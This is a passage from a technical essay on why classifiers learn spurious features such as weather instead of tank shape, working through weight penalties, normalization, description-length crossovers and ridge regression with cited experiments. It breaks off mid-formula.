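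### Brightness against shape

A small calculation shows how a penalty on weights can select the weather. Describe each photograph by two numbers. Brightness is +1 for a dark picture and −1 for a bright one. Shape is +0.1 if the picture has the outline of a tank and −0.1 if it does not. In training both always agree with the label, which is now +1 for a tank and −1 for none. Suppose the classifier must give a score of +1 to every tank picture and −1 to every empty one. Its weights then have to satisfy

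w_brightness + 0.1 w_shape = 1

Many pairs of weights give a weighted sum of 1. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is proportional to the feature values, (1, 0.1). Dividing these values by 1² + 0.1² = 1.01 gives weights of 0.990 and 0.099.

| Rule | Brightness weight | Shape weight | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Score for a tank in the wrong weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
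| Smallest L2 penalty | 0.990 | 0.099 | 0.990 | 1.089 | −0.980 |
| Brightness alone (smallest L1 penalty) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shape alone | 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 | +1 |

With the weights that have the smallest L2 norm, brightness supplies 0.990 of the score and shape only 0.0099. The shape feature is a tenth as large as brightness and also gets a tenth of the weight, so its share of the score is a hundredth as large. In general, each feature's share is proportional to the square of its size. When a tank appears on a sunny day, the brightness term changes sign and the score falls to about −0.98, so the classifier confidently answers "no tank".

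A classifier that used shape alone would be right in any weather, but it would need a weight of 10 and a sum of squares of 100 instead of 1. Under a Gaussian prior with variance 1, it is about 10²¹ times less probable than the L2 solution before any data arrive. A Laplace prior with b = 1 makes shape alone only about 8,000 times less probable than brightness alone.

The L1 penalty gives shape zero weight. Each unit of score adds 1 to the penalty if it comes from brightness and 10 if it comes from shape, so the penalty is smallest when the whole score comes from brightness. The lasso often does this with correlated features, keeping one and discarding the rest. The elastic net, which adds the L1 and L2 penalties together, was developed partly to address this. In this example, it would give shape some weight only if the coefficient on the L2 part were more than nine times the coefficient on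 the L1 part, and even then brightness would have most of the weight.

The weights that minimise the penalty depend on the units the designer chose for each feature, not on which feature is the core one. Multiplying the shape values by 10 makes both features ±1, and the smallest L2 weights become 0.5 and 0.5. A tank in the wrong weather then scores exactly zero. The L1 penalty is the same for every way of dividing a total weight of 1 between the two features. Multiplying the shape values by 10 again reverses the original result, with shape supplying 0.990 of the score.

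Statisticians usually rescale the columns of a table to a common spread before they apply ridge or the lasso, which removes differences in scale between the features of interest if those features are the columns. In a photograph the columns are pixels, and rescaling them does not equalize brightness and shape. Suppose the weather shifts every pixel by some amount, while a tank in a fixed position shifts only 1 per cent of the pixels by the same amount, half of them darker and half lighter. As a distance in pixel space, the weather's effect is √100, or 10, times as large as the tank's, because it covers 100 times as many pixels. This is the same ratio as in the example, so brightness again contributes 0.990 of the score when the pixel weights have the smallest L2 norm.

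L1 gives a different result on the same pixels. In the training pictures, the pixels that a tank darkens vary twice as much as the background, because the tank and the clouds darken them together. A unit of weight changes the score most there, so L1 puts all the weight on those pixels. Half of the score then comes from shape, and a tank in sunshine scores zero instead of −1. L1 gave shape no weight when the same photographs were described by two inputs, brightness and shape.

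### Faint features and nonlinear features

Shape in this example is faint but easy to compute, because a classifier can use it with one large weight. Other features are hard to use because no weighted sum of the inputs can detect them, however large the weights. For example, a tank may be dark against pale ground or pale against dark trees. Suppose that every picture, with or without a tank, is as likely to appear as its photographic negative, and that pixel values are measured from mid-grey, so that a negative reverses every sign. The linear scores w·x + b for a picture and its negative then average to b. This means b must be positive to label both versions of a tank correctly, but negative to label both versions of an empty scene correctly. No linear classifier can do both, even if the pixels are rescaled.

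A network with a hidden layer can compute such features, but the penalty may be larger. For example, suppose a single measurement ranges from −1 to 1, and the network must output a score of +1 for a tank and −1 for no tank. If a measurement of 1 means a tank and −1 means no tank, the smallest possible penalty, measured as half the sum of squared weights, is 1. If instead 0 means a tank and both extremes mean no tank, the score has to rise and then fall, which takes at least two hidden units and raises the smallest penalty to 4. Stretching the measurement by a factor of 4 would reduce every slope and bring the penalty back to 1, but the network would still need the second unit. Scale therefore affects the penalty for both kinds of feature, but only the nonlinear kind needs extra computation. A designer who finds that a classifier ignores tank shape would need to know whether the problem is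 scale or nonlinearity before trying to fix it by rescaling.

The L2 penalty for using a faint feature also depends on depth. In a chain of D layers that each multiply by one weight, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a total slope of m is D·m^(2/D). A feature ten times fainter needs ten times the slope, which multiplies the penalty by 100 with one layer, by 10 with two and by about 3 with four. The 100-to-1 ratio in the table therefore applies to the linear classifier, and the same L2 penalty can disadvantage faint features much less in a deeper network.

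Applied to weight matrices, the penalty can favour networks that keep only a few directions of their input. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the fact that the sum of squared weights in a matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each of several perpendicular directions. In its experiments, stronger weight decay left matrices with fewer singular values of appreciable size. Moderate decay could improve performance on new data, but too much made the weights collapse. The directions lost under stronger decay could include a faint feature, though these experiments were not about spurious features, and the paper notes that comprehensive evidence from larger networks is missing.

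### Normalization layers

Smaller weights do not necessarily give a flatter function in the many deep networks that contain normalization layers. Batch normalization, the most common type in image classifiers, takes each unit's scores for a batch of training examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The network then applies a separately learned scale and offset. Halving all the weights going into a unit also halves the scores, their mean and their standard deviation, so the output does not change.

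van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that an L2 penalty on such weights has no regularizing effect in the usual sense. Training can make the penalty as small as it likes by shrinking the weights, without making the function any simpler. The same holds for layer normalization, which language models commonly use, if the whole weight matrix of a layer shrinks together.

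If batch normalization is added after the linear score in the tank example, and each batch contains equal numbers of tank and empty pictures, every pair of weights that scores tanks higher gives exactly +1 for tanks and −1 for empty pictures. Shape alone no longer needs a weight of 10, since a weight of 0.001 gives the same output, so the penalty no longer favours one rule over another. Brightness still has an advantage at the start of training. If both weights are drawn at random from the same Gaussian, the brightness term is the larger one about 94 per cent of the time.

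Weight decay still affects how such a network trains. If the weights are α times as large, the function is the same but its gradient is 1/α as large, and a change of a given size also turns a longer weight vector through a smaller angle. The direction of the weights therefore moves at an effective learning rate of

η_eff = η / ‖w‖²

Gradient steps tend to lengthen the weight vector, and weight decay shortens it. van Laarhoven calculated that under plain gradient descent the length settles in proportion to (η/λ)^(1/4). Substituting this into the formula for the effective learning rate makes that rate proportional to √(ηλ). The paper prints √(η/λ), which must be a slip, because setting η in proportion to 1/λ, as it recommends, keeps ηλ constant but not η/λ. Without decay, the weights can keep growing, and the effective learning rate falls towards zero.

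He tested this with a small image network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Test error stayed roughly constant along the lines where the theory predicted a constant effective learning rate. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every step, λ made almost no difference unless it was large.

The argument usually does not apply to the last layer, because no normalization follows it and its weights still set the size of the final scores. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports experiments in which weight decay, at four penalty strengths, shrank the output layer much less than two layers whose weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output. An ordinary L2 preference can therefore remain in the output layer, where it acts on whatever features the earlier layers have computed.

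### Weight decay in large networks

Recent work extends the learning-rate explanation to language models. These models are often trained on so much text that they process most of it only once, so they have little opportunity to memorize it. D'Angelo and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million parameters. Even without weight decay, it performed almost the same on new text as on training text, so there was hardly any overfitting to prevent. Weight decay still lowered the final training loss, although a penalty that trades fit for simplicity would be expected to raise it.

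They then trained a model without decay but adjusted its learning rate at every step so that η/‖w‖ matched the runs with decay. The length is not squared here because Adam already rescales gradients. The new run reproduced the entire loss curve, but only at full numerical precision. In the lower-precision arithmetic that most large models use, the run without decay broke down partway through. Decay therefore also helped keep low-precision training stable, which adjusting the learning rate did not do.

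Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, describe weight decay as mainly a second learning-rate setting. Under AdamW, the weights settle at a size where each step changes them by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ), so doubling the learning rate η has the same effect on that fraction as doubling the decay coefficient λ. *HyperTransfer* (2026) similarly derives that two optimizers with different decay coefficients can in principle follow the same loss curve if their effective learning rates match. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) holds the size of each weight matrix fixed throughout training. The sum of squares in those matrices is then constant, so an L2 penalty on them could not favour one function over another.

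D'Angelo and colleagues propose a different mechanism for image classifiers, which usually pass over their data many times. They compared runs that ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same value of the penalized objective. The runs that had used a large learning rate early on still had lower test error, so the L2 objective can't explain the difference. They suggest that weight decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the loss from falling to zero. Gradient descent on small random batches then stays noisy, and the noise steers training towards functions that are less sensitive to changes in the weights. They support this explanation with experiments but present it as a conjecture.

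They claim in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but soften this to "seldom valuable" in their conclusion. The softer claim is better, though later work on repeated data gives reason to doubt even that. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models many times over on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With the usual decay of 0.1, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse on new text than one of 600 million. When they also tuned the decay, larger models did steadily better, and the best value for the two largest was 3.2, about 30 times the usual one. This appears to fit the textbook account, in which a larger model needs a stronger penalty to keep it from overfitting.

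Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the trade-off across hundreds of models of up to 1 billion parameters. They modelled the extra loss from rereading text as

P × (number of repeats) × (parameters ÷ distinct tokens)

and estimated P separately for each decay setting. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 per cent. It also raised the loss at every compute budget when models read the text only once, so strong decay paid off only where there was overfitting to prevent.

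These results show that decay can reduce overfitting but do not show how. Lovelace and colleagues raised λ tenfold at a fixed learning rate, which also raised ηλ tenfold, so their comparison cannot separate a penalty on complexity from a change in effective learning rate. Kim and colleagues have stronger evidence for a complexity penalty, because they tuned the learning rate both with and without the extra decay, and tuning it alone did not prevent the overfitting. An unusual learning rate schedule like the one in the GPT-2 experiment might still have prevented it, but neither group appears to have tried one.

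Even a complete account of decay in terms of learning rates would not explain which features it favours. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found that decay slows the growth of the loss's sharpness, meaning its curvature in the steepest direction. They treat this as separate from decay's role in selecting features, which they consider established by earlier work. Han and colleagues trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of decay, then trained them further on new tasks. In some cases, a model with more decay predicted ordinary text worse, as measured by validation loss, but learned the new tasks better. The extra decay had also made categories easier to separate with a linear score on the model's internal features. When a network has computed both brightness and shape internally, the two-feature problem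 arises again in that linear score, with units chosen by training instead of by the designer.

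## When a simple irrelevant feature beats a complex true one

The brightness rule made no mistakes on the original photographs, but most spurious features are less reliable. If the photographers had gone out on more days, they would eventually have photographed a tank in sunshine. Each such picture reduces the advantage the brightness rule gets from being short, and a simple formula gives the number of pictures needed to cancel it.

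### The crossover

Let L be the length of a rule in the two-part code and d the average number of bits it needs per label. With N examples, the totals are

L_core + N · d_core  and  L_shortcut + N · d_shortcut

If the shortcut needs more bits per label than the core rule, the core rule has the smaller total once

N > (L_core − L_shortcut) / (d_shortcut − d_core)

The right-hand side is the crossover. Marty and colleagues derive the same trade-off by averaging over datasets. They measure d as the excess over any randomness in the labels, which cancels in the subtraction because it is the same for both rules.

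Suppose that the shortcut gives the wrong answer on a share q of the examples, and that it allows for this by giving its answers a probability of 1 − q. Its average number of bits per label is then

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

At q = 0.05, a right answer takes 0.074 bits and a wrong one 4.32, for an average of 0.286 bits per example. Over a large dataset, the total is about the same as for a list of the exceptions. The next table gives the crossover for a core rule that is 1,000 bits longer than the shortcut and never wrong. A counterexample is an example on which the shortcut fails.

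| Share of counterexamples | Extra bits per label for the shortcut | Crossover, in examples | Counterexamples by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.811 | about 1,230 | 308 |
| 5% | 0.286 | about 3,490 | 175 |
| 1% | 0.081 | about 12,400 | 124 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | about 87,700 | 88 |
| 0 | 0 | never | none |

Between the 5 per cent row and the 0.1 per cent row, the number of examples needed rises 25-fold, while the number of counterexamples needed halves, because a rarer exception is more surprising and takes more bits to correct. The number of counterexamples is therefore a better rough guide than the size of the dataset to whether it is past the crossover.

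The core rule may also make mistakes, for instance when a tank is completely hidden. If the core rule is wrong on 1 per cent of examples and the shortcut is wrong on 5 per cent, the difference in bits per label drops from 0.286 to 0.206, and the crossover moves from 3,490 examples to about 4,860. If the core rule is wrong as often as the shortcut, there is no crossover.

The shape rule never wins on the original tank photographs either, because none of them contradicted the brightness rule. A few counterexamples would not have helped much. Suppose 5 of the 100 photographs had shown tanks in sunshine. Correcting the brightness rule's errors would have taken about 29 bits, but the shape rule is 180 bits longer by the invented lengths used earlier. No mixture of weather in 100 photographs could have closed that gap, because sending all 100 labels one by one takes at most 100 bits. With 5 per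 cent counterexamples, the shape rule would have needed about 630 photographs to win, or about 3,490 if the gap had been 1,000 bits.

Some versions of the principle look stricter but can still favour a shortcut. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, a 2026 paper, has the learner select the shortest predictor consistent with all the data. A single sunny tank in the data rules out the plain brightness rule, but not "answer tank if the picture is dark, or if it is photograph 37". Picking out one photograph in 100 takes only 6.6 more bits, so the learner would choose this patched rule, which gets every new picture of a sunny tank wrong.

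This argument assumes a learner that minimizes the total number of bits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) builds such a learner by adding the encoding length of the network to the training loss. Ordinary training does not include this term, so whether ordinary networks switch rules at the crossover is an empirical question.

### A test with coloured digits

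Marty and colleagues tested this on a variant of Colored MNIST, a standard set of tinted handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was below 5. The digit's shape was the core feature, and its colour, red or green, was the simple spurious one. In one environment, digits of 5 and above were red and lower ones were green. In the other, the colours were reversed. The share of images from each environment therefore set how often colour agreed with the label.

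In their first experiment, a quarter of the images came from the second environment. The rule "red means 5 or more" was right 75 per cent of the time, while the shape always determined the label. The researchers trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on random subsets of increasing size, and measured reliance on each feature as the fall in accuracy after shuffling it. The networks relied mainly on colour when trained on few images and mainly on shape when trained on many. The only explicit penalty was a very light weight decay of 0.0001, so the preference for colour on small subsets probably came mostly from the network and the training procedure.

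To predict where the switch should happen, they needed the length of each rule in bits. They estimated it with prequential coding, which infers a rule's length from how quickly a learner picks it up. Counting parameters would not help, because the same network can hold either rule.

Imagine again a sender and a receiver who both have the images, and who also have identical copies of the training program. The sender transmits the first label. Both then train a network on that one example and use its predictions to encode the second label, train again on two examples to encode the third, and so on. The sender never has to transmit a rule, because the receiver can train the same network from the labels that have already arrived. If pᵢ is the network trained on the first i − 1 labels, the whole message takes

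Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits. The early labels take about 1 bit each, since the network has learned almost nothing, and later labels take fewer. Had both sides started with the final network p_N, the message would have been shorter. The difference is the estimated length of the rule:

L(p_N) ≈ Σ [ log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

If a learner guesses at random on the first 20 photographs and is certain and correct from then on, its rule has a length of 20 bits, or 200 bits if it guesses on the first 200. On a graph of test loss against the number of training examples, the length is the area between the curve and its final level.

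Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had already used description length to measure how much effort it takes to extract a linguistic property from a language network's internal representations. Accuracy, the usual measure, often failed to distinguish trained representations from random ones. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) applied description length to networks that turn one sequence into another, partly because it allows a direct comparison between two candidate rules.

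Retraining after every label would take too long, so Marty and colleagues retrained at exponentially spaced dataset sizes and used each network to encode the next block of labels. To measure the length of the colour rule alone, they shuffled the other features so that only colour predicted the label, and did the same for the other rules. They took the bits per label from the loss on test images drawn from the original mixture. They also counted partly trained networks as candidates, since a crude digit recognizer has a shorter description than a good one.

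The predicted switch is the dataset size at which a second feature replaces the first as the candidate with the smallest total. The observed switch is the size at which shuffling the second feature starts to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the first. Marty and colleagues compared the two while varying how reliable the features were and how complex one of them was. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 and were close to equal. For example, when colour agreed with the label less often, networks switched away from it at smaller dataset sizes, as the formula predicts.

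This is good evidence that the trade-off is real, at least for small networks on simple images. It is weaker evidence that networks prefer rules that are short by any independent measure, because the researchers derived the lengths from how fast the same kind of network learns. The experiment shows that how fast a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will rely on when both are present. This wasn't obvious in advance, but applying it requires training many networks on each feature first, which is why the researchers kept to toy images.

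*Neural Redshift* (2024) gives related evidence by varying the network instead of the data. Each image showed a digit next to a band of coloured pixels, and both the digit and the colour's intensity matched the target number. Changing the activation function or the scale of the weights gave some networks a stronger bias towards low complexity, and those networks relied on the colour.

### When more data favours the wrong rule

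The crossover formula has no term for which feature is the core one. With enough data, the learner switches to whichever rule needs the fewest bits per label, and that rule may depend on an accident of how people collected the data.

In a second experiment, Marty and colleagues drew equal numbers of images from the two environments, so colour alone predicted the label correctly only half the time. They also flipped 15 per cent of the labels, which limited the shape rule to 85 per cent accuracy. They then replaced the rightmost column of 32 pixels in each image with a watermark from that environment's bank of 50 random patterns. The two banks had no patterns in common. Because the colours followed the flipped labels, a network that recognized the environment from the watermark and combined it with the colour could get every label right, including the flipped ones. Recognizing the watermarks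 takes a lot of memorizing, since listing one bank in full would use 50 × 32, or 1,600, bits.

A version with tanks would need two photographers. One photographs tanks under cloud and empty forest in sunshine, and the other does the reverse, so brightness alone doesn't predict the label. Each photographer uses a large set of lenses, and each lens leaves its own pattern of specks. The specks identify the photographer, so specks and brightness together predict the label perfectly, while a rule based on tank shape misses the tanks that are completely hidden.

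In the experiment, the networks' reliance on digit shape rose with dataset size up to intermediate sizes, then fell as they came to rely on the watermarks instead. The shape rule needs an extra H(0.15) ≈ 0.61 bits per label, and with enough images these bits outweigh the length of the watermark rule. A network that relies on the watermarks does better on new images from the same two environments, but it cannot be expected to work in an environment whose watermarks were not in its training data.

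More noise in the digit labels made the switch come earlier, and larger banks of watermarks made it come later, as the formula predicts. According to one figure caption in the paper, greater complexity makes the switch come earlier, but this must be an error because it contradicts both the text and the derivation.

The core rule may be the best choice only within a limited range of dataset sizes. Take the core rule that is wrong on 1 per cent of examples and beats the shortcut after 4,860. Suppose there is also a rule that identifies the environment, never makes a mistake, and is 10,000 bits longer than the core rule. It overtakes the core rule at 10,000/0.0808, or about 124,000 examples, so the core rule is the best choice between about 4,860 and 124,000 examples. If the environment rule were only 300 bits longer, it would overtake the core rule at about 3,700 examples, before the core rule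 had overtaken the shortcut. The learner would then switch from the shortcut to the environment rule without ever choosing the core rule.

Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can act as a form of regularization, because the complex rule then doesn't improve the fit enough to justify its complexity. This follows from the theory, but I doubt it is practical advice. A designer would have to know the upper limit on the data, which requires already knowing about the environment-specific feature, and training on less data also produces a worse version of the core rule. The researchers tested the two limits in separate experiments, so none included both a simple shortcut and a complex one.

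Another limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the theory compares rules that use entirely separate features, so it predicts a sudden switch. The networks switched gradually, presumably because a mixture of both features works best near the crossover. Real tasks have many partly predictive features that interact, and there may be no single dominant one. It is safer to read the crossover as the point where most of the reliance shifts from one feature to the other than as the point where the shortcut disappears.

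### Which feature gets ahead in training

Code length concerns the rule a learner ends up with. A related condition, for how training begins, comes from Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. Let α be the share of examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The spurious feature gets ahead if

β_spurious · (2α − 1) > β_core

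where the βs are the strengths of the two features. The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples that agree minus the share that disagree. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the feature is no better than a coin flip.

The condition is easiest to derive for a linear classifier trained by gradient descent. Suppose that shape has the value +c for a tank and −c for no tank, and that brightness is +s or −s. Both weights start at zero, so every score is zero and every example has equal influence. Every example raises the shape weight, so it grows in proportion to c. A share α of the examples raise the brightness weight and 1 − α lower it, so it grows in proportion to s(2α − 1). As with the L2 penalty, each feature's contribution to the score depends on the square of its size, and is proportional to c² for shape and s²(2α − 1) for brightness. On a tank in sunshine the two contributions have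 opposite signs, and the classifier starts to move towards the wrong answer if s²(2α − 1) > c².

In a linear model, the strength β is the square of the feature's size. In the earlier example, brightness had a size of 1 and shape a size of 0.1, so β_core is 0.01 and brightness gets ahead whenever α is above 50.5 per cent. This could happen even if the photographs had almost no connection between tanks and weather. If brightness were only twice the size of shape, it would need to agree with the label on more than 62.5 per cent of the pictures, and if the two were the same size, it could never get ahead.

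Fazla and Hashemi prove the condition for extremely wide networks in which separate sets of weights handle the core and spurious features. When it holds, the expected loss at the start of training decreases for examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label and increases for the others. They also report that a two-feature linear model changes its behaviour where the condition predicts. However, they used the sizes of the features as β in that check, while the derivation requires the squares of those sizes, so it does not test the theorem exactly.

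A more general version of their result allows features to vary in strength from one example to the next. A counterexample with a faint spurious feature and a clear core feature, perhaps a tank in full view under weak sunshine, can then improve from the start while others get worse. They also trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. The network's scores for the backgrounds alone settled much faster than its scores for the birds alone.

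*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut was more available to wide networks when it correlated more strongly with the true label. But *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that networks could favour a less predictive feature if it was more available.

A classifier may not end up relying on the feature it learns first. In the linear tank example, if training went on long enough without a penalty, a few pictures of tanks on sunny days would eventually force the shape weight up, because no linear rule can classify every picture correctly without relying mainly on shape. How long this takes depends heavily on the number of these counterexamples.

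*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case where the core feature is nonlinear. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a relationship that no linear score can detect. The third number equals the label except on a share q of the examples, and the remaining numbers are random. A network with one hidden layer trains on a fresh batch of examples at each step.

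They proved that the network learns the third number first. If q is small enough compared with 1/log d, the network ends up almost always right on examples where the third number agrees with the label and almost always wrong on counterexamples. This happens even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if the third number were uninformative. Once the network is confident about most examples, they contribute very little to each update, and there are too few counterexamples to compensate.

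When q was a larger, fixed share, the simulations went differently. The third number lost some of its influence after a while, the core feature caught up, and the network came to classify both groups correctly. It did not forget the spurious feature, which remained in its own group of hidden units. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they worked out a simplified version with a single unit, in which the core feature grows at a rate of

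2q(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q)

This is 0.280 for 5 per cent counterexamples and 0.091 for 1 per cent, so the core feature grows about three times more slowly with the rarer counterexamples. Under the description-length formula, the same change required about three and a half times as much data. For small q, both quantities are roughly proportional to q log(1/q). The two calculations start from quite different assumptions, so I find their agreement encouraging, though the simplified version leaves out a good deal.

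### What the network already knows

Both calculations so far concern networks that start from random weights. Most large systems start from a pretrained network, which has already learned many features from other data. Pretraining changes the rule lengths in the crossover formula. Marty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that it shortens the robust rule, so that the network would adopt it with fewer examples.

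The same argument applies to the shortcut, because pretraining can shorten that rule too. If it shortens both rules by the same number of bits, the gap and the crossover stay the same. If it shortens the shortcut more, the core rule needs more data than before. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* tested whether two quantities together predict how much a feature influences a language model after further training. They are how easily a simple classifier can extract the feature from the pretrained model, and the evidence for the feature, meaning how often it occurs with the label in the new training data. Features that were easier to extract needed less evidence to influence the model, and nothing in this result favours core features over spurious ones.

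The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a language model trained to separate code from prose, using data in which all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model classified by language. Both rules fitted the training data perfectly, as in the tank story, so the outcome depended on which feature was easier for that model. The post concludes that language is in some sense a stronger feature than code.

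Some direct evidence suggests that pretraining shortens descriptions, but it is unclear how far it reduces the quantity used in the crossover formula. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) measured the code length of linguistic features in models pretrained on different amounts of text, and found that most of the reduction came within the first 100 million words. That code length includes the bits for the labels as well as the length of the rule. The length of the rule did not fall consistently across tasks, and it was generally shortest for models with no pretraining, because a classifier that can extract almost nothing has a very short description.

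### Conditions and their direction

The table assumes that the other conditions stay fixed.

| Condition | Which rule it favours | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger correlation between the spurious feature and the label | The shortcut | Crossover formula; proof for early training by Fazla and Hashemi; experiments by Marty and colleagues |
| More counterexamples | The core rule. With none, the shorter of two perfect rules wins at any dataset size | Crossover formula; proof for very rare counterexamples and simulations for common ones by LaBonte and Muthukumar |
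| More data from the same source | The core rule over a simple shortcut that sometimes fails, but a complex environment-specific rule over a noisy core rule | Both experiments by Marty and colleagues |
| Larger complexity gap | The simpler rule, which is the shortcut in the first experiment and the core rule in the second | Crossover formula; watermark experiment by Marty and colleagues |
| More noise in the core feature | The shortcut, or the environment-specific rule | Crossover formula; watermark experiment by Marty and colleagues |
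| Prior knowledge from pretraining | Whichever feature pretraining has made easier to extract | *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*; no direct test of the crossover |

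## How penalty strength changes reliance on the spurious feature

A stronger penalty increases reliance on a spurious feature in some experiments and reduces it in others. A small ridge regression example shows how the increase happens.

### Two features of equal size

In the earlier tank example, brightness won because it had ten times the scale of shape. Suppose instead that both features have mean 0 and variance 1, so neither gains anything from its units. They have a correlation of α, and the label equals the core feature. If both features only take the values +1 and −1, a correlation of 0.9 means that they agree on 95 per cent of photographs. Suppose also that data are unlimited, so that overfitting plays no part. Ridge regression minimizes

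average of (label − w_core · core − w_spurious · spurious)² + λ(w_core² + w_spurious²)

Setting the slopes to zero gives two equations:

(1 + λ) w_core + α w_spurious = 1

α w_core + (1 + λ) w_spurious = α

Their solution is

w_core = (1 + λ − α²)/D,  w_spurious = αλ/D,  where D = (1 + λ)² − α²

The table uses α = 0.9. Its last two columns give the score for a tank, whose correct value is 1.

| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious ÷ core | Tank under cloud | Tank in sunshine |
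|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.44 | 0.499 | 0.313 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

As the penalty strength λ increases, the spurious weight peaks at λ = √(1 − α²), or about 0.44, and then falls, but its ratio to the core weight keeps rising towards 0.9.

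The core feature equals half of (core + spurious) plus half of (core − spurious). Because the two features usually agree, their sum varies much more than their difference. Ridge keeps a share 1.9/(1.9 + λ) of the weight on the sum but only 0.1/(0.1 + λ) of the weight on the difference. At λ = 0.1, these shares are 95 per cent and 50 per cent. Only the difference distinguishes the core feature from the spurious one, so as its weight approaches zero, the model's weights on the two features become equal.

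A large λ shrinks both weights towards zero, so the spurious weight eventually falls too. Each weight is then roughly the feature's own covariance with the label divided by λ, with no correction for the overlap between the two features. This gives about 1/λ for the core feature and 0.9/λ for the spurious one.

Only the sign of the score determines the class, so the ratio of the weights matters more than their size. In this example, without noise in the core feature, a tank in sunshine always has a positive score, though a very small one. If the outline detector adds random error with a variance of 0.25, the weights at λ = 0 are 0.43 for shape and 0.51 for brightness, and a tank in sunshine scores −0.08 on average. The error has the same effect on the weights as an L2 penalty of 0.25 on the core weight alone.

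### Ridge regression with limited data

A penalty doesn't help when data is unlimited and noise-free, because λ = 0 already gives perfect predictions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses the more realistic case of limited data and noisy labels. In the paper's model, each input has d core numbers and d spurious ones, and the label is a weighted sum of the core numbers plus noise.

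The measure of reliance, C, is the covariance between the model's output for a composite image and the label of the original photograph. The composite keeps the original background, such as blue water behind a boat, but replaces the boat with an object from an unrelated photograph, such as a truck. If the model's output for such composites still varies with the original labels, the background must be responsible. In the two-variable example, C equals α times the spurious weight.

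Without a penalty, and with at least as many examples as inputs, C is zero on average. Least squares then gives

estimated weights = true weights + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε

where Z is the table of inputs and ε the label noise. The true weights on the spurious numbers are zero, and the noise term averages to zero. A single training run can still show some reliance by chance, but it becomes negligible when examples greatly outnumber inputs. The result requires a linear relation between the label and the core numbers, and a model that receives those numbers without error.

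With a penalty, Bombari and Mondelli show that C is close to the value it would have with unlimited data and a stronger penalty τ, defined by

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) Σ eⱼ/(eⱼ + τ)

The eⱼ are the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the data along a set of perpendicular directions. With more data, τ approaches λ.

These formulas can be applied to a larger version of the example, with 400 core numbers, each with a spurious partner at a correlation of 0.9, and label noise with a variance of 0.25. With 2,000 examples, the expected squared error on new data from the same source, beyond the unavoidable noise, is 0.167 at λ = 0 and reaches its minimum of 0.093 when λ is about 0.10. At that setting, the spurious weights are about 0.25 times the true core weights, and they keep growing until λ is about 0.35. A designer who tunes λ on held-out data would therefore choose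 a value at which reliance on the spurious features is substantial and still increasing with λ. With 20,000 examples, the best λ is about 0.01, and the spurious weights fall to about 0.045 times the true core weights.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that the best in-distribution λ lies in the range where C is positive and rising. They assume that the data are Gaussian, that examples outnumber inputs, and that the core numbers are uncorrelated with one another and have unit variance. They also require the ratio of inputs to examples to be below a limit that becomes stricter as the core and spurious features become more correlated. The example with 400 pairs would need about 840,000 examples to meet this limit, but the calculation gives the same ordering with 2,000, so meeting the limit is far from necessary.

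Relying on the spurious inputs improves in-distribution accuracy here because they carry information about the label. The model has to estimate 800 weights from noisy data, and spreading weight over correlated inputs gives smaller errors than trying to separate their effects exactly.

### Simple backgrounds and real images

Bombari and Mondelli connect simplicity to the largest eigenvalue of the spurious feature's own covariance. If a change of weather brightens all the background pixels together, most of the background's variance lies along one direction and the largest eigenvalue is high. A background of unrelated specks spreads the same variance over many directions. One of their upper bounds on C is proportional to

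τ × (largest spurious eigenvalue − v)/v

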